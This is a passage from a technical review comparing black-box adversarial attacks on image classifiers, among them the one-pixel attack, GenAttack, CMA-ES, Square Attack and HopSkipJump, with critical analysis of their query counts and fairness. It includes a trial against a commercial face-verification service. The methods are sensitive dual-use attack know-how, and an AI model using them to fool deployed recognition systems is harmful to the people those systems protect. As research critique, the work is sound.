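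Su and colleagues tested three networks on two versions of CIFAR-10. One came from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and contains images with unexplained blurring, rotation and bad pixels. The other was the original test set. These are the success rates when any wrong category counts:

| Network | Evolved pixel, Kaggle images | Random pixel, Kaggle images | Evolved pixel, original images |
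|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The high Kaggle figures became well known, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, quotes a similar one of 70.97%. The results on the original images give a better idea of the danger to an ordinary classifier, because Su and colleagues kept only images that the network had classified correctly, whereas their Kaggle set included images it had already misclassified. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) also counted only correctly classified images. The networks were more accurate and more confident on the original images, which also contributed to the lower success rates.

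Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet on 150 ImageNet photographs and succeeded on 16.04% of them. Each photograph had about 50 times as many pixel positions as a CIFAR-10 image, but the team used the same number of generations and candidates for both, so a longer search might have succeeded on more photographs.

The attack also needed many queries. On the Kaggle images, a success took 12,400 to 20,000 queries on average, depending on the network. Each image had nine targeted attempts, one for each wrong category, and the network counted as fooled if any of them succeeded. At 40,000 queries per attempt, the search could use up to 360,000 on one image.

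It isn't clear that differential evolution was worth this many evaluations. It seems to do better than trying random pixels, especially on VGG16, but Su and colleagues describe the random search in two incompatible ways. In one place it tries 100 random pixels per image, and in another both methods get 80,000 evaluations. If the random search had only 100 tries, its 49.70% on the all-convolutional network is remarkably good, and we can learn almost nothing about differential evolution from the comparison.

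A simple exhaustive search would have been a harder baseline to beat. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so trying each one with the eight most extreme colours, those with red, green and blue each at zero or full strength, takes 8,192 queries. The average successful evolutionary attack took more than that, and each query in the exhaustive search returns the scores for all nine wrong categories. This search would miss any pixel that works only with an intermediate colour, but it shows how small the problem is on such images. On a 227-by-227 photograph, the same search would take about 412,000 queries, so evolutionary search is more useful there.

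Changing more pixels made the attack more successful and less conspicuous. The success rate on the all-convolutional network rose from 68.71% with one pixel to 86.53% with three. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) allowed five pixels and added a penalty for distortion to the fitness function. The average change was 19.39 brightness steps per colour channel, compared with 123 to 145 steps in the single-pixel attacks by Su and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

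### GenAttack against ZOO

Alzantot and colleagues made query cost the centre of their study. They ran GenAttack, their genetic algorithm, and ZOO on the same models, with 1,000 MNIST digits, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet photographs. The attacks were targeted, with a random target category for each image. The query counts are medians over successful attacks:

| Images | GenAttack success | GenAttack queries | ZOO success | ZOO queries | Ratio of queries |
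|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 | about 2,100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 | about 2,600 |
| ImageNet | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 | about 240 |

Alzantot and colleagues attribute the gap to ZOO's way of estimating gradients. ZOO updates the image after every 256 queries, without first estimating a full gradient, which would take 1,568 queries on a digit. The fact that GenAttack usually finished in fewer than 1,568 queries therefore does not by itself support their explanation.

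On a linear loss, using 256 queries to measure 128 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image gives an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about $\sqrt{128/3072} = 0.20$. Spending those queries on random mirrored pairs, as in the NES attack, gives the same cosine. Measuring one value at a time is no less accurate per query than using random directions, so it can't explain a gap of thousands by itself. The update step may matter more, because ZOO changes only the values it has just measured, while the NES attack changes every value in the image.

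The two attacks in the table also had different goals. ZOO builds on an attack that tries to fool the model while keeping the L2 distortion small. GenAttack accepts any change within an L-infinity bound. To make the comparison fair, Alzantot and colleagues set that bound to the average L-infinity distortion of ZOO's successful images. This equalizes the largest change to a single value. But GenAttack still had the easier task, because it could change every value by that amount, while minimizing L2 distortion favors leaving most values nearly unchanged.

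The different goals also affect when an attack should stop. GenAttack stops as soon as the model returns the target category. An attack that minimizes distortion may succeed early and then continue searching for a smaller change. Alzantot and colleagues describe ZOO's counts as the queries necessary for success, but the counts look more like the length of a fixed schedule. A CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values as a digit image, yet ZOO's median was slightly lower on CIFAR-10. On the digits, ZOO used enough queries to estimate about 1,350 full gradients, which is a lot for an attack that only needs to cross a decision boundary once. This evidence is indirect, and a count of the queries ZOO had used at its first success would show which reading is right.

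On ImageNet, by contrast, ZOO failed on 82 of the 100 photographs, and queries spent after a success can't explain those failures. As Alzantot and colleagues configured it, ZOO was a poor method for targeted attacks on large images. Its median query count covers only the 18 successes, so the ratio of 240 is less informative than the difference in success rates.

### The NES attack as a fairer rival

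The NES attack, which appeared around the same time, gives a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from giving up gradient estimation. Like ZOO, it estimates a gradient, but like GenAttack, it stays within an L-infinity bound and stops at the first success. Ilyas and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with the same network architecture and the same bound of 0.05, again on 1,000 images with random targets. It succeeded on 99.6% of the images, with a mean of 4,910 queries.

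ZOO's median on CIFAR-10 is about 420 times the NES attack's mean of 4,910 queries. An attacker can therefore achieve most of the reported 2,600-fold reduction while still estimating gradients. The NES mean is about six times GenAttack's median of 804, but this probably overstates the difference, because medians are usually lower than means in this setting. GenAttack also failed on 3.5% of its images, compared with 0.4% for the NES attack, which had a query budget ten times as large.

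On ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues compared the methods by their median queries at the first success:

| Method | Median queries |
|---|---|
| Plain genetic algorithm | 97,493 |
| NES attack | 14,737 |
| AutoZOOM | 13,099 |
| GenAttack | 11,081 |

AutoZOOM's count is for a much looser task, since its L-infinity distortion at that point was 0.75, while GenAttack and the NES attack were limited to 0.05. GenAttack needed 25% fewer queries than the NES attack in this table. But in the NES attack's own published test, on 1,000 photographs under the same bound, the median was 11,550 queries, a difference of only 4% from GenAttack's count. The two tests used different photographs, so such a small gap isn't evidence for either family.

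The plain genetic algorithm is a more informative comparison because, like the NES attack, it searched every value of the photograph. It needed more than six times as many queries as the NES attack. GenAttack closed the gap by searching a coarse grid, 96 by 96, and by reducing its mutations when progress stopped. Alzantot and colleagues made both changes at once, so we can't tell from their test how much each one helped. The NES attack could have used a coarse grid too, and a fair comparison would have included that version.

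### What an existence proof supports

Xu and colleagues claimed only that a classifier isn't robust if an automatic search finds a way to evade it, and even an inefficient attack can show this. Choosing between two attacks also requires evidence of how many queries each one uses, because a method can succeed on every image and still waste most of its queries.

The early studies support evolutionary search most strongly where the attacker has no usable gradient to estimate. Xu and colleagues' files are the clearest example. Dong and colleagues describe more recent targets of the same kind, including prompts and AI agents' sequences of actions. These candidates consist of discrete parts, so an attacker can't change them by a tiny amount in some direction.

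For small changes to photographs, the early query counts are now mainly of historical interest. In 2019, Meunier and colleagues compared evolution strategies with gradient estimators, and Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack against both kinds of method. Zheng and colleagues published a benchmark in 2023. These later results are a better guide to choosing an attack today than the factor of 2,000, which mostly reflects the large number of queries needed by ZOO, the method used for comparison.

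## Controlled comparisons when the model returns scores

In 2019, Meunier and colleagues compared several evolution strategies with two strong competing attacks on the same photographs, using the same perturbation bound and query budget. CMA-ES fooled Inception-v3 on more images than a leading gradient estimator and used over a third fewer queries. But some of the other evolutionary methods did much worse than that estimator, so we can't predict how well a method will do from its family.

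### Evolution strategies against two rivals

The main test used untargeted attacks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, with an L-infinity bound of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per photograph. One competing method was the bandit attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which estimates gradients and carries its estimate from step to step.

The other was the parsimonious attack, which Moon, An and Song published in 2019. Strong L-infinity attacks with full access usually move nearly every value by the whole $\epsilon$, so this attack considers only $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$. It divides the image into a coarse grid and searches for better signs for the blocks, one local change at a time. Then it refines the grid and repeats the search. For example, a 2-by-2 grid in one colour channel has only four signs to choose. Splitting each block into four gives 16 signs,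 but the search then starts from a coarse pattern that already works fairly well.

The evolution strategies used a fixed grid of 50 by 50 tiles with three colours, which gave 7,500 values to search. Most of the strategies searched continuous values and used the tanh function to stay within the bound. A signs-only version instead kept a probability of $+\epsilon$ for each tile, drew a random pattern from those probabilities for each query, and adjusted the probabilities based on the results.

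| Attack (50 by 50 tiles, except parsimonious) | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 99.2% | 630 | 259 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 98.7% | 623 | 191 |
| Parsimonious | 98.4% | 702 | 222 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, signs only | 97.4% | 485 | 38 |
| (1+1)-ES, Cauchy steps | 97.3% | 510 | 63 |
| Bandit | 95.1% | 995 | 249 |
| (1+1)-ES, Gaussian steps | 92.8% | 661 | 66 |
| Differential evolution | 76.0% | 699 | 149 |
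| Random search around a fixed centre | 38.2% | 527 | 5 |

The 0.8-point gap between CMA-ES and the parsimonious attack on 10,000 photographs is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The query counts are a little less certain, since two tables in the same paper list 702 and 722 queries for the parsimonious attack in what looks like the same test.

The bandit attack and CMA-ES have almost the same median query count. Each fooled the model on nearly half of all the photographs within about 250 queries. CMA-ES leads because of the harder photographs, where the bandit attack needed many more queries or ran out of them.

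Meunier and colleagues think differential evolution and the (1+1)-ES with Gaussian steps did badly because they expand too slowly for the tanh encoding, where the best values lie at infinity. The 76% is therefore a result for differential evolution with this encoding, and a version that searched signs might do better. Random search around a fixed centre still succeeded on 38% of the photographs. The rise from 38% to 99% is a rough measure of what CMA-ES gains by learning from its queries.

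Powell's method, an older technique that optimizes without gradients but isn't evolutionary, succeeded on only 7.3% of the photographs. It needs a number of queries proportional to the number of values before its search gets under way.

### One random tiled pattern

Many of the low median query counts have little to do with searching. Meunier and colleagues drew one random pattern per image, setting each tile to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ with equal probability, and found that a single such query often fools a network at the usual bound. The same number of tiles worked best for all three networks they tried and at every noise strength. Inception-v3 was harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-16, perhaps because it combines filters of several sizes and some of them respond less to a given tile.

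A filter that averages a 3-by-3 window shows why tiles work better than ordinary noise. If the nine pixels change by $\pm\epsilon$ independently, most of the changes cancel and their sum is typically about $3\epsilon$ in magnitude. If one tile covers the whole window, all nine pixels change in the same direction and the magnitude is $9\epsilon$.

Random search had a median of five queries, so it succeeded on about 19% of all the photographs (half of its successes) within five random draws. Against VGG-16, signs-only diagonal CMA-ES with 30 by 30 tiles had a median of two queries. An attack can't learn much in two queries, so this median mostly reflects how easily random tiles fool VGG-16.

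The encoding affects these early successes. The signs-only search uses the full bound from the first query, while with tanh and a starting width of 1, Gaussian draws move a tile by only about 56% of the bound on average. This probably explains most of the difference between medians of 38 and 191 for diagonal CMA-ES. A gradient estimator is even less likely to succeed early, because its first queries are tiny probes that have almost no chance of changing the label.

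### Harder tasks

A random pattern will rarely produce one particular wrong category out of 999, so targeted attacks depend much more on the search itself. Meunier and colleagues ran them on 1,000 photographs with a budget of 100,000 queries:

| Attack | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 100% | 6,662 | 4,692 |
| Parsimonious | 100% | 7,184 | 5,116 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 94.0% | 6,768 | 3,797 |
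| Bandit | 92.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 |
| (1+1)-ES, Cauchy steps | 83.2% | 9,789 | 6,049 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, signs only | 64.2% | 8,957 | 4,619 |

The bandit attack needed 3.8 times as many queries as CMA-ES, up from 1.6 times in the untargeted test. The (1+1)-ES and the signs-only search, which had the lowest mean query counts for successful untargeted attacks, fell below the bandit attack in success rate.

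Meunier and colleagues attribute the signs-only version's lower success rate to its restriction to full-strength changes. The parsimonious attack has the same restriction and succeeded on every photograph, so the restriction can't be the whole reason. The signs-only version's search method may matter more. It draws a new random pattern for each query, so the same probabilities can score well on one query and badly on the next. It also can't refine its grid.

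All the attacks succeeded less often under smaller bounds. At a bound of 0.03, CMA-ES succeeded on 96.7% of photographs, the parsimonious attack on 95.7% and the bandit attack on 92.7%. At 0.01, the rates fell to 80.4%, 80.3% and 72.9%.

The parsimonious attack led in the last test, which used a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples. With 1,000 images, a bound of about 0.03 and 20,000 queries, it fooled the network on 42% of images, with a mean of 1,130 queries. CMA-ES reached 40.2% with a mean of 1,676. The difference in success rate is 18 images in 1,000, which could be chance. Tile size had a larger effect, as CMA-ES reached 30.4% on a 10-by-10 grid and 40.2% on a 20-by-20 grid. The parsimonious attack doesn't need the attacker to choose a final grid in advance.

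On the same network, the bandit attack reached 34.8%, and an attack with full access to the network reached 36% by taking 20 steps along the true gradient. More accurate gradient estimates would therefore have helped the bandit attack very little here, unless it also used them differently.

### Three strategies on one grid

Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, compared CMA-ES with a (1+1)-ES and a natural evolution strategy (NES). All three had the same loss, the same 32-by-32 grid in three colours and the same budget of 10,000 queries. These are the results on ResNet-50, where the bound is 0.05 unless stated:

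| | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted success | 70.68% | 89.83% | 99.87% |
| Mean queries, successes only | 88.5 | 532.9 | 281.2 |
| Median queries | 17 | 19 | 21 |
| Untargeted success at a bound of 0.01 | 22.13% | 35.70% | 83.53% |
| Targeted success | 6.22% | 4.24% | 77.09% |

CMA-ES also had the highest success rate on Inception-v3 and VGG-16. But the comparison isn't a fair test of gradient estimation, because Qiu and colleagues ran NES with a population of one. The NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per step, in mirrored pairs.

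In the plain formula, the centre moves by an amount proportional to $L(m+\sigma u)\,u$. Cross-entropy is never negative, so with one candidate the centre always moves towards that candidate, even if the candidate made the loss worse. Suppose the loss is 2.1 along $u$ and 1.9 along $-u$. An attacker who draws both directions in turn moves the centre about 2.1 units forward and 1.9 units back, for a net gain of 0.2 from 4 units of movement. With a mirrored pair, the attacker would subtract one score from the other before moving the centre, which avoids the wasted movement. Some implementations subtract an average score instead, but the published settings don't mention this.

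A better-configured gradient estimator succeeds much more often on this network. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the bandit attack on ResNet-50 with the same bound and budget, it succeeded on 98.6% of images, about one percentage point below CMA-ES.

The medians again mostly reflect the random starting tiles. Qiu and colleagues drew the starting values from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and clipped the perturbation at 0.05. If they applied both steps as described, about 96% of the tiles began at the full bound, so all three algorithms started from nearly the same kind of random pattern. CMA-ES had a population of 25 candidates and a median of 21 queries, so it fooled the network on half of the images before it first updated its distribution.

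### How far the covariance matrix could adapt

CMA-ES differs from its two rivals in having a covariance matrix, but in this experiment the matrix had too little time to learn. There were $n = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values. With standard weights, a population of 25 gives $\mu_{\mathrm{eff}} \approx 7.3$, and the standard learning rates are approximately

$$c_1 \approx \frac{2}{n^2} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-7}, \qquad c_\mu \approx \frac{2\,(\mu_{\mathrm{eff}} - 2 + 1/\mu_{\mathrm{eff}})}{n^2} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{-6}$$

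Each generation therefore replaces about 1.36 millionths of the matrix. An attack that used its whole budget ran for 400 generations:

$$1 - (1 - 1.36 \times 10^{-6})^{400} \approx 0.0005$$

The average successful untargeted attack on ResNet-50 took 281 queries, or about 11 generations, and about 99.95% of the starting matrix remained at the end.

One direction can change more than the matrix as a whole, because the path term acts only along the direction in which the centre has been moving. But even on a linear loss whose gradient stays the same for all 400 generations, these settings would raise the variance along the gradient by only about 10%, so the candidates would spread about 5% further in that direction.

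### What explains the lead of CMA-ES

Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES explores better because it uses a population, but say that this needs further testing. A population gives only a small advantage on a simple loss. On the smooth bowl used earlier to compare progress per query, averaging the best 12 of 25 candidates with standard weights gains about 0.22 units per query at the best step length, compared with 0.20 for the (1+1)-ES. This 10% difference in speed can't explain the gap between success rates of 6% and 77%.

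The query counts suggest that the (1+1)-ES either succeeded early or stalled for thousands of queries. Its untargeted successes on ResNet-50 took 88.5 queries on average, so at most 9% of them can have taken 1,000 queries or more.

Clipping could cause this. Suppose the search holds a value of 1 for a tile, which clipping reduces to 0.05 in the image. If the step size has shrunk to 0.1, the value would have to fall by more than nine standard deviations before the model received a different input. Most tiles then effectively stop changing. CMA-ES averages its best candidates, which brings conflicting values closer to zero. After the first generation, a typical value in its centre is about 0.37 instead of 1, so more of the tiles can still change. This explanation assumes the search kept the unclipped values, which the paper doesn't specify.

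The results of Meunier and colleagues also suggest that the set-up affected success rates. On Inception-v3 with the same loss, bound and budget, their Gaussian (1+1)-ES succeeded on 92.8% of photographs, and that of Qiu and colleagues on 69.5%. The two teams' rates for CMA-ES were much closer, at 99.2% and 98.9%. The targeted tests show the same pattern, although the networks differed. CMA-ES needed 4,692 queries to fool the network on half of the images in one study and 4,876 in the other. The (1+1)-ES with Cauchy steps succeeded on about 42% of images within 6,049 queries, but the version that clipped Gaussian steps succeeded on only 6% within 10,000.

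CMA-ES therefore seems to tolerate a poor encoding much better than the (1+1)-ES. This is an advantage for an attacker who can't test many settings on the target, but it doesn't mean CMA-ES searches several times faster when both methods are set up well.

### Square Attack and a genetic algorithm built from its parts

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with bandits and SignHunter on 1,000 photographs, and took the figures for the parsimonious attack and CMA-ES from earlier papers. The bound was again 0.05 and the budget 10,000 queries.

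| Attack | Inception-v3: success | Inception-v3: mean queries | ResNet-50: success | ResNet-50: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.7% | 197 | 100% | 73 |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 471 | 99.9% | 129 |
| CMA-ES (earlier figures) | 99.2% | 630 | 100% | 270 |
| Parsimonious (earlier figures) | 98.5% | 722 | – | – |
| Bandit | 96.6% | 957 | 98.6% | 727 |

Square Attack has the lowest mean query count on both networks with no loss in success rate, so the low mean doesn't come from failing on hard images. It can also place its squares anywhere, while the evolution strategies in the table were restricted to a fixed grid.

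In *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022) built QuEry Attack, a genetic algorithm that combines Square Attack's striped starting patterns and square mutations with crossover and a population of 70. This makes it a fairly direct test of whether a population improves on a single candidate. They used 200 images, allowed up to 84,000 queries on ImageNet, and did not compare it with a gradient estimator.

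At a bound of 12 brightness steps, close to the usual 0.05, QuEry Attack had medians of 22 queries on Inception-v3, 13 on ResNet-50 and 1 on VGG-16. All three medians are smaller than the population size, so for half of the images, a random striped pattern fooled the model before the algorithm had performed any selection or crossover.

A bound of 6 brightness steps leaves more for the search to do:

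| Network | QuEry Attack: success | QuEry Attack: median queries | Square Attack: success | Square Attack: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 99.5% | 276 | 99.0% | 263 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 211 | 99.0% | 248 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 77 | 100% | 86 |

The success counts differ by one or two images out of 200. Using a population doesn't seem to hurt much here, but it doesn't clearly save queries.

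QuEry Attack has a larger lead on CIFAR-10, but Square Attack's figures look unreliable. Against Inception-v3, Square Attack succeeded on 95.5% of images at a bound of 6 brightness steps but only 89.5% at a bound of 24. Every change allowed at 6 is also allowed at 24, so a working attack should do at least as well with the looser bound. The software or its settings may have lowered Square Attack's success rate. Lapid and colleagues describe weeks of trouble with broken code for other attacks. They couldn't run a third method, AdversarialPSO, on the same networks, and they repeated one set of its results in every row of their tables.

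### A better crossover that needs gradients

A much larger improvement in evolutionary search appeared in May 2026. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, kept an ordinary genetic algorithm and changed only its crossover. Their attack joins two parents, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, by a curve and picks children from points along it:

$$B(t) = (1-t)^2\,\delta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\delta_c + t^2\,\delta_2$$

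The control point $\delta_c$, which bends the curve, starts halfway between the parents. The attack then adjusts it so that points along the curve raise the model's loss. On ImageNet, with an L-infinity bound of 4 brightness steps, the new crossover raised the success rate from 83.3% to 100% and cut the mean number of queries from 16,446 to 375.

But MoCo-EA uses the model's true gradient to adjust the control point, so it needs full access to the model. Each crossover takes five gradient steps, and each step uses three points on the curve. A generation with 30 candidates needs 345 forward passes and the equivalent of 225 backward passes, but the published query count includes only the forward passes. Kim and colleagues report that a standard 40-step gradient attack needs about 40 forward and 40 backward passes. On ImageNet, MoCo-EA typically finished after one generation, so most of its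 progress came from the gradient steps and evolution had little time to contribute.

The genetic algorithm used for comparison was also weak, because it didn't use tiling and its mutations were small, with a standard deviation of 2% of the bound, or 0.08 of a brightness step on ImageNet. The experiment shows that mixing parents value by value wastes information that a gradient could supply. An attacker who sees only scores would have to estimate that gradient, and Kim and colleagues didn't measure how many queries this would take.

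They also rounded each input value to the nearest fifth, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. On CIFAR-10, MoCo-EA then succeeded on 53.8% of images and a standard gradient attack on 13.5%. This result fits the usual argument for evolutionary search, since mutation and selection work without a gradient. However, AutoAttack's 0% in the same table is hard to explain, because its standard version includes Square Attack, which also needs no gradient.

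### Loss, tiling, starting point and tuning

Switching from one algorithm to another usually changes several other things too. Some of the experiments changed only one part of an attack, which gives a scale for judging the gaps between algorithms. The first five rows and the last are for Inception-v3, and the two Square Attack rows are for ResNet-50:

| What changed | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
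|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES: cross-entropy to margin loss | 97.3% to 98.8% | 510 to 347 | 63 to 63 |
| CMA-ES: cross-entropy to margin loss | 99.2% to 99.4% | 630 to 491 | 259 to 246 |
| CMA-ES: 30 to 50 tiles per side | 98.9% to 99.2% | 589 to 630 | 232 to 259 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES: tanh to signs only | 98.7% to 97.4% | 623 to 485 | 191 to 38 |
| (1+1)-ES: Gaussian to Cauchy steps | 92.8% to 97.3% | 661 to 510 | 66 to 63 |
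| Square Attack: random start to stripes | 100% to 100% | 91 to 73 | 26 to 11 |
| Square Attack: scattered pixels to squares | 100% to 100% | 339 to 73 | 53 to 11 |
| Bandit to CMA-ES, both with 50 tiles per side | 95.1% to 99.2% | 995 to 630 | 249 to 259 |

Changing the shape of the altered region cut the mean query count for Square Attack by 78%, while switching from the bandit attack to CMA-ES cut the mean by 37%. Changing only the loss, from cross-entropy to margin, cut the mean for the (1+1)-ES by 32%. Meunier and colleagues didn't report the bandit attack with the margin loss, so we don't know how much it would have gained. The loss also affects the comparison with Square Attack, which uses a margin. With cross-entropy, the Cauchy (1+1)-ES needed 2.6 times as many queries as Square Attack on Inception-v3, but with the margin loss it needed only 1.8 times as many.

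CMA-ES and the bandit attack used the same number of tiles, so tiling doesn't explain the lead of CMA-ES. The starting point could explain part of it, because only CMA-ES tests large random patterns from the beginning. A study could easily remove this difference by trying the same 25 random tiled patterns on every image and then running each attack only on the images where all 25 fail. For ResNet-50 at the usual bound, this would exclude about half of the images and leave the ones on which the search matters. None of these studies did this.

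Tuning is harder to equalize. Meunier and colleagues left their evolution strategies at the default settings of a public software library, so the strategies' advantage didn't come from tuning those settings to the test. But they tried many optimizers and reported the best ones in their main results, which is also a form of tuning. An attacker with a single target and 10,000 queries can't try a dozen optimizers first and would have to choose one based on results on other models.

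## Controlled comparisons when the model returns only a label

Evolution strategies have a weaker record against gradient estimators when the model returns only a label. In 2019, an evolution strategy shrank the changes needed to fool face-recognition models far faster than existing label-only attacks. But HopSkipJump, a gradient estimator that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, did better than that strategy on ten of the eleven networks in a 2026 comparison.

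### A flat loss with a jump

Any loss computed from the label alone is flat until the image crosses the decision boundary, where the loss jumps. Where it is flat, finite differences are zero and all candidates in an evolutionary search score the same.

Label-only attacks therefore start with an image that already fools the model, such as random noise, and make it more like the original. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, write the task as

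$$\min_{x^*}\; D(x^*, x) + P(x^*)$$

where $D$ is the distance from the original image $x$, and the penalty $P$ is zero if $x^*$ fools the model and infinite if it doesn't. The attacker can compute the distance without a query. The query only shows whether the candidate is still on the right side of the boundary.

Studies of these attacks usually report how small the change is after a fixed number of queries. Some give the L2 distance, and others give the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values, so a fourfold reduction in MSE is only a twofold reduction in distance.

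### A random walk and an estimated normal

The boundary attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) is a random walk along the model's decision boundary. The attacker adds a random change to the current image, moves slightly towards the original, and keeps the result if it still fools the model. This is close to a (1+1)-ES that minimizes distance to the original. Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, say it needs more queries than newer attacks.

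HopSkipJump estimates a gradient at the one place where labels do change. One round goes as follows:

1. Use binary search between the original and a fooling image to find a point $x_b$ on the boundary.
2. Query the model at $x_b + \sigma z_i$ for many small random changes $z_i$.
3. Add up the changes that fool the model and subtract the ones that don't.
4. Step in the resulting direction, then use binary search to return to the boundary, moving towards the original.

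The sum in the third step approximates the normal, which is the direction at right angles to the boundary:

$$\hat n \propto \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i z_i, \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } x_b + \sigma z_i \text{ fools the model} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In this sum, movements along the boundary tend to cancel, leaving mostly the movement across it. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019), which uses a similar estimate, notes that this step takes most of the queries but that the attacker can send them all at once.

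In a simple example, an image has only two values, $a$ and $b$, the original is at $(0, 0)$, and the model is fooled wherever $0.6a + 0.8b$ is at least 2. The shortest successful change has length 2. An attacker starts at $(5, 0)$ and uses binary search towards the original to find the boundary at $(3.33, 0)$. From there, a small step along $(2, 1)$ fools the model and a small step along $(1, -1)$ doesn't, so the estimated normal to the boundary is $(2, 1) - (1, -1) = (1, 2)$. The true normal points along $(3, 4)$. A step of length 3.33 along the estimate leads to $(4.82, 2.98)$, and a second binary search towards the original ends at $(1.83, 1.13)$. After two labels and two binary searches, the distance from the original has fallen from 5 to 2.15.

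With more values, the estimate is much worse. On a flat boundary, $N$ labels over $d$ values give a cosine between the estimated and true normals of about

$$\cos(\hat n, n) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2N}{2N + \pi d}}$$

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a normal to the decision boundary estimated from 100 labels has a cosine of only 0.02 with the true normal. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) also reports large errors in the estimated normal, even after reducing the number of values, but keeps the estimate because it still shrinks the L2 change efficiently.

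For the same number of queries, labels give a cosine about 13% higher than mirrored pairs of scores. A mirrored pair takes two queries per direction, while a label takes only one because the attacker already knows that the centre lies on the boundary. Most of the extra queries in a label-only attack therefore come from starting far from the original and returning to the boundary after every step.

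### An evolution strategy against face recognition

Dong and colleagues attacked three face-recognition models with a (1+1)-CMA-ES, a (1+1)-ES that also adapts a covariance matrix. They simplified it in several ways to save queries and computing time. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw a random change on a 45-by-45 grid with three colours, using a separate spread for each of the 6,075 values.
2. Keep about a twentieth of the values, favouring those with large spreads, and set the rest to zero.
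3. Enlarge the change smoothly to the full 112 by 112 pixels and add a pull towards the original image.
4. Query the model, and accept the result if it still fools the model and is closer to the original.

After each success, the strategy widens the spreads of values that have changed consistently in recent successes. The one-fifth rule sets the strength of the pull toward the original image, which is necessary because random steps alone almost never reduce the distance to it. With the published step size and equal spreads over all 37,632 values of a face image, a random step is almost twice as long as the distance to the original and nearly at right angles to the direction of the original. By a theorem in the same paper, the chance of an improvement is then at most about one in 35,000.

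Dong and colleagues compared this attack with the boundary attack and two gradient estimators on 500 pairs of photographs. The attacker altered one photograph so that the model no longer recognized the two as the same person. These are the typical changes per value against the SphereFace model, in brightness steps out of 255, calculated from the average MSE:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
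|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 10.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Boundary attack | 38.7 | 24.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Optimization attack | 27.9 | 13.7 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| Label-only NES attack | 95.4 | 49.7 | 39.5 | 21.9 |

At 5,000 queries, the evolution strategy's MSE was about 33 times smaller than its best rival's, so its change to the image was about six times smaller. By 100,000 queries, the boundary attack's MSE was almost as low. The methods ranked in much the same order on the other two models, on a second collection of faces, and for impersonation, where the attack had to make the model mistake one person for another. The evolution strategy also led on 100 ImageNet photographs.

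Both gradient estimators in this test use many labels to compute each value. The label-only NES attack uses 25 queries to estimate one score and about 40 scores to estimate one gradient, so it makes fewer than five updates in 5,000 queries. The optimization attack measures the distance to the boundary along different directions, using a binary search for each. Unlike HopSkipJump, neither attack estimates the boundary's normal from single labels.

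The rivals also ran at their default settings, while the evolution strategy searched a small grid. In a test with 10,000 queries, Dong and colleagues added the parts of their attack one at a time:

| Version, against SphereFace | MSE |
|---|---|
| Plain (1+1)-ES with the pull towards the original | 0.00026 |
| With adapted spreads | 0.00024 |
| With adapted spreads and selected values | 0.00017 |
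| Complete attack, including the 45-by-45 grid | 0.000034 |

The first three versions appear to search all the pixels. If so, the grid made the largest difference, cutting the MSE by 80%, while adapting the spreads cut it by only 8%. The spreads had time to adapt. Each success replaces 0.1% of the current values, so if one query in five succeeds, 10,000 queries replace about 86% of the original ones.

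Dong and colleagues also tried the attack on Tencent's face-verification service, using ten pairs of photographs and up to 10,000 queries per pair. The service returned a similarity score, which the team turned into a label by counting anything above 90 as a match. The evolution strategy reached an average MSE of 0.0025, compared with 0.0163 for the boundary attack and 0.0171 for the optimization attack. These errors correspond to changes of about 13 brightness steps per value for the evolution strategy and 33 for the other two. The label-only NES attack failed. An attacker could have used the scores, so the trial doesn't show that labels were the best way to attack the service.

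### EvolBA and the claim about hard images

Tajima and Ono (2024), in *EvolBA*, combined diagonal CMA-ES with the boundary attack and compared it with HopSkipJump. Their attack draws 117 candidates around a boundary point and queries all of them. It then moves in the direction

$$v \propto \sum_{\text{fooling}} w_i z_i \;-\; \sum_{\text{not fooling}} w_j z_j$$

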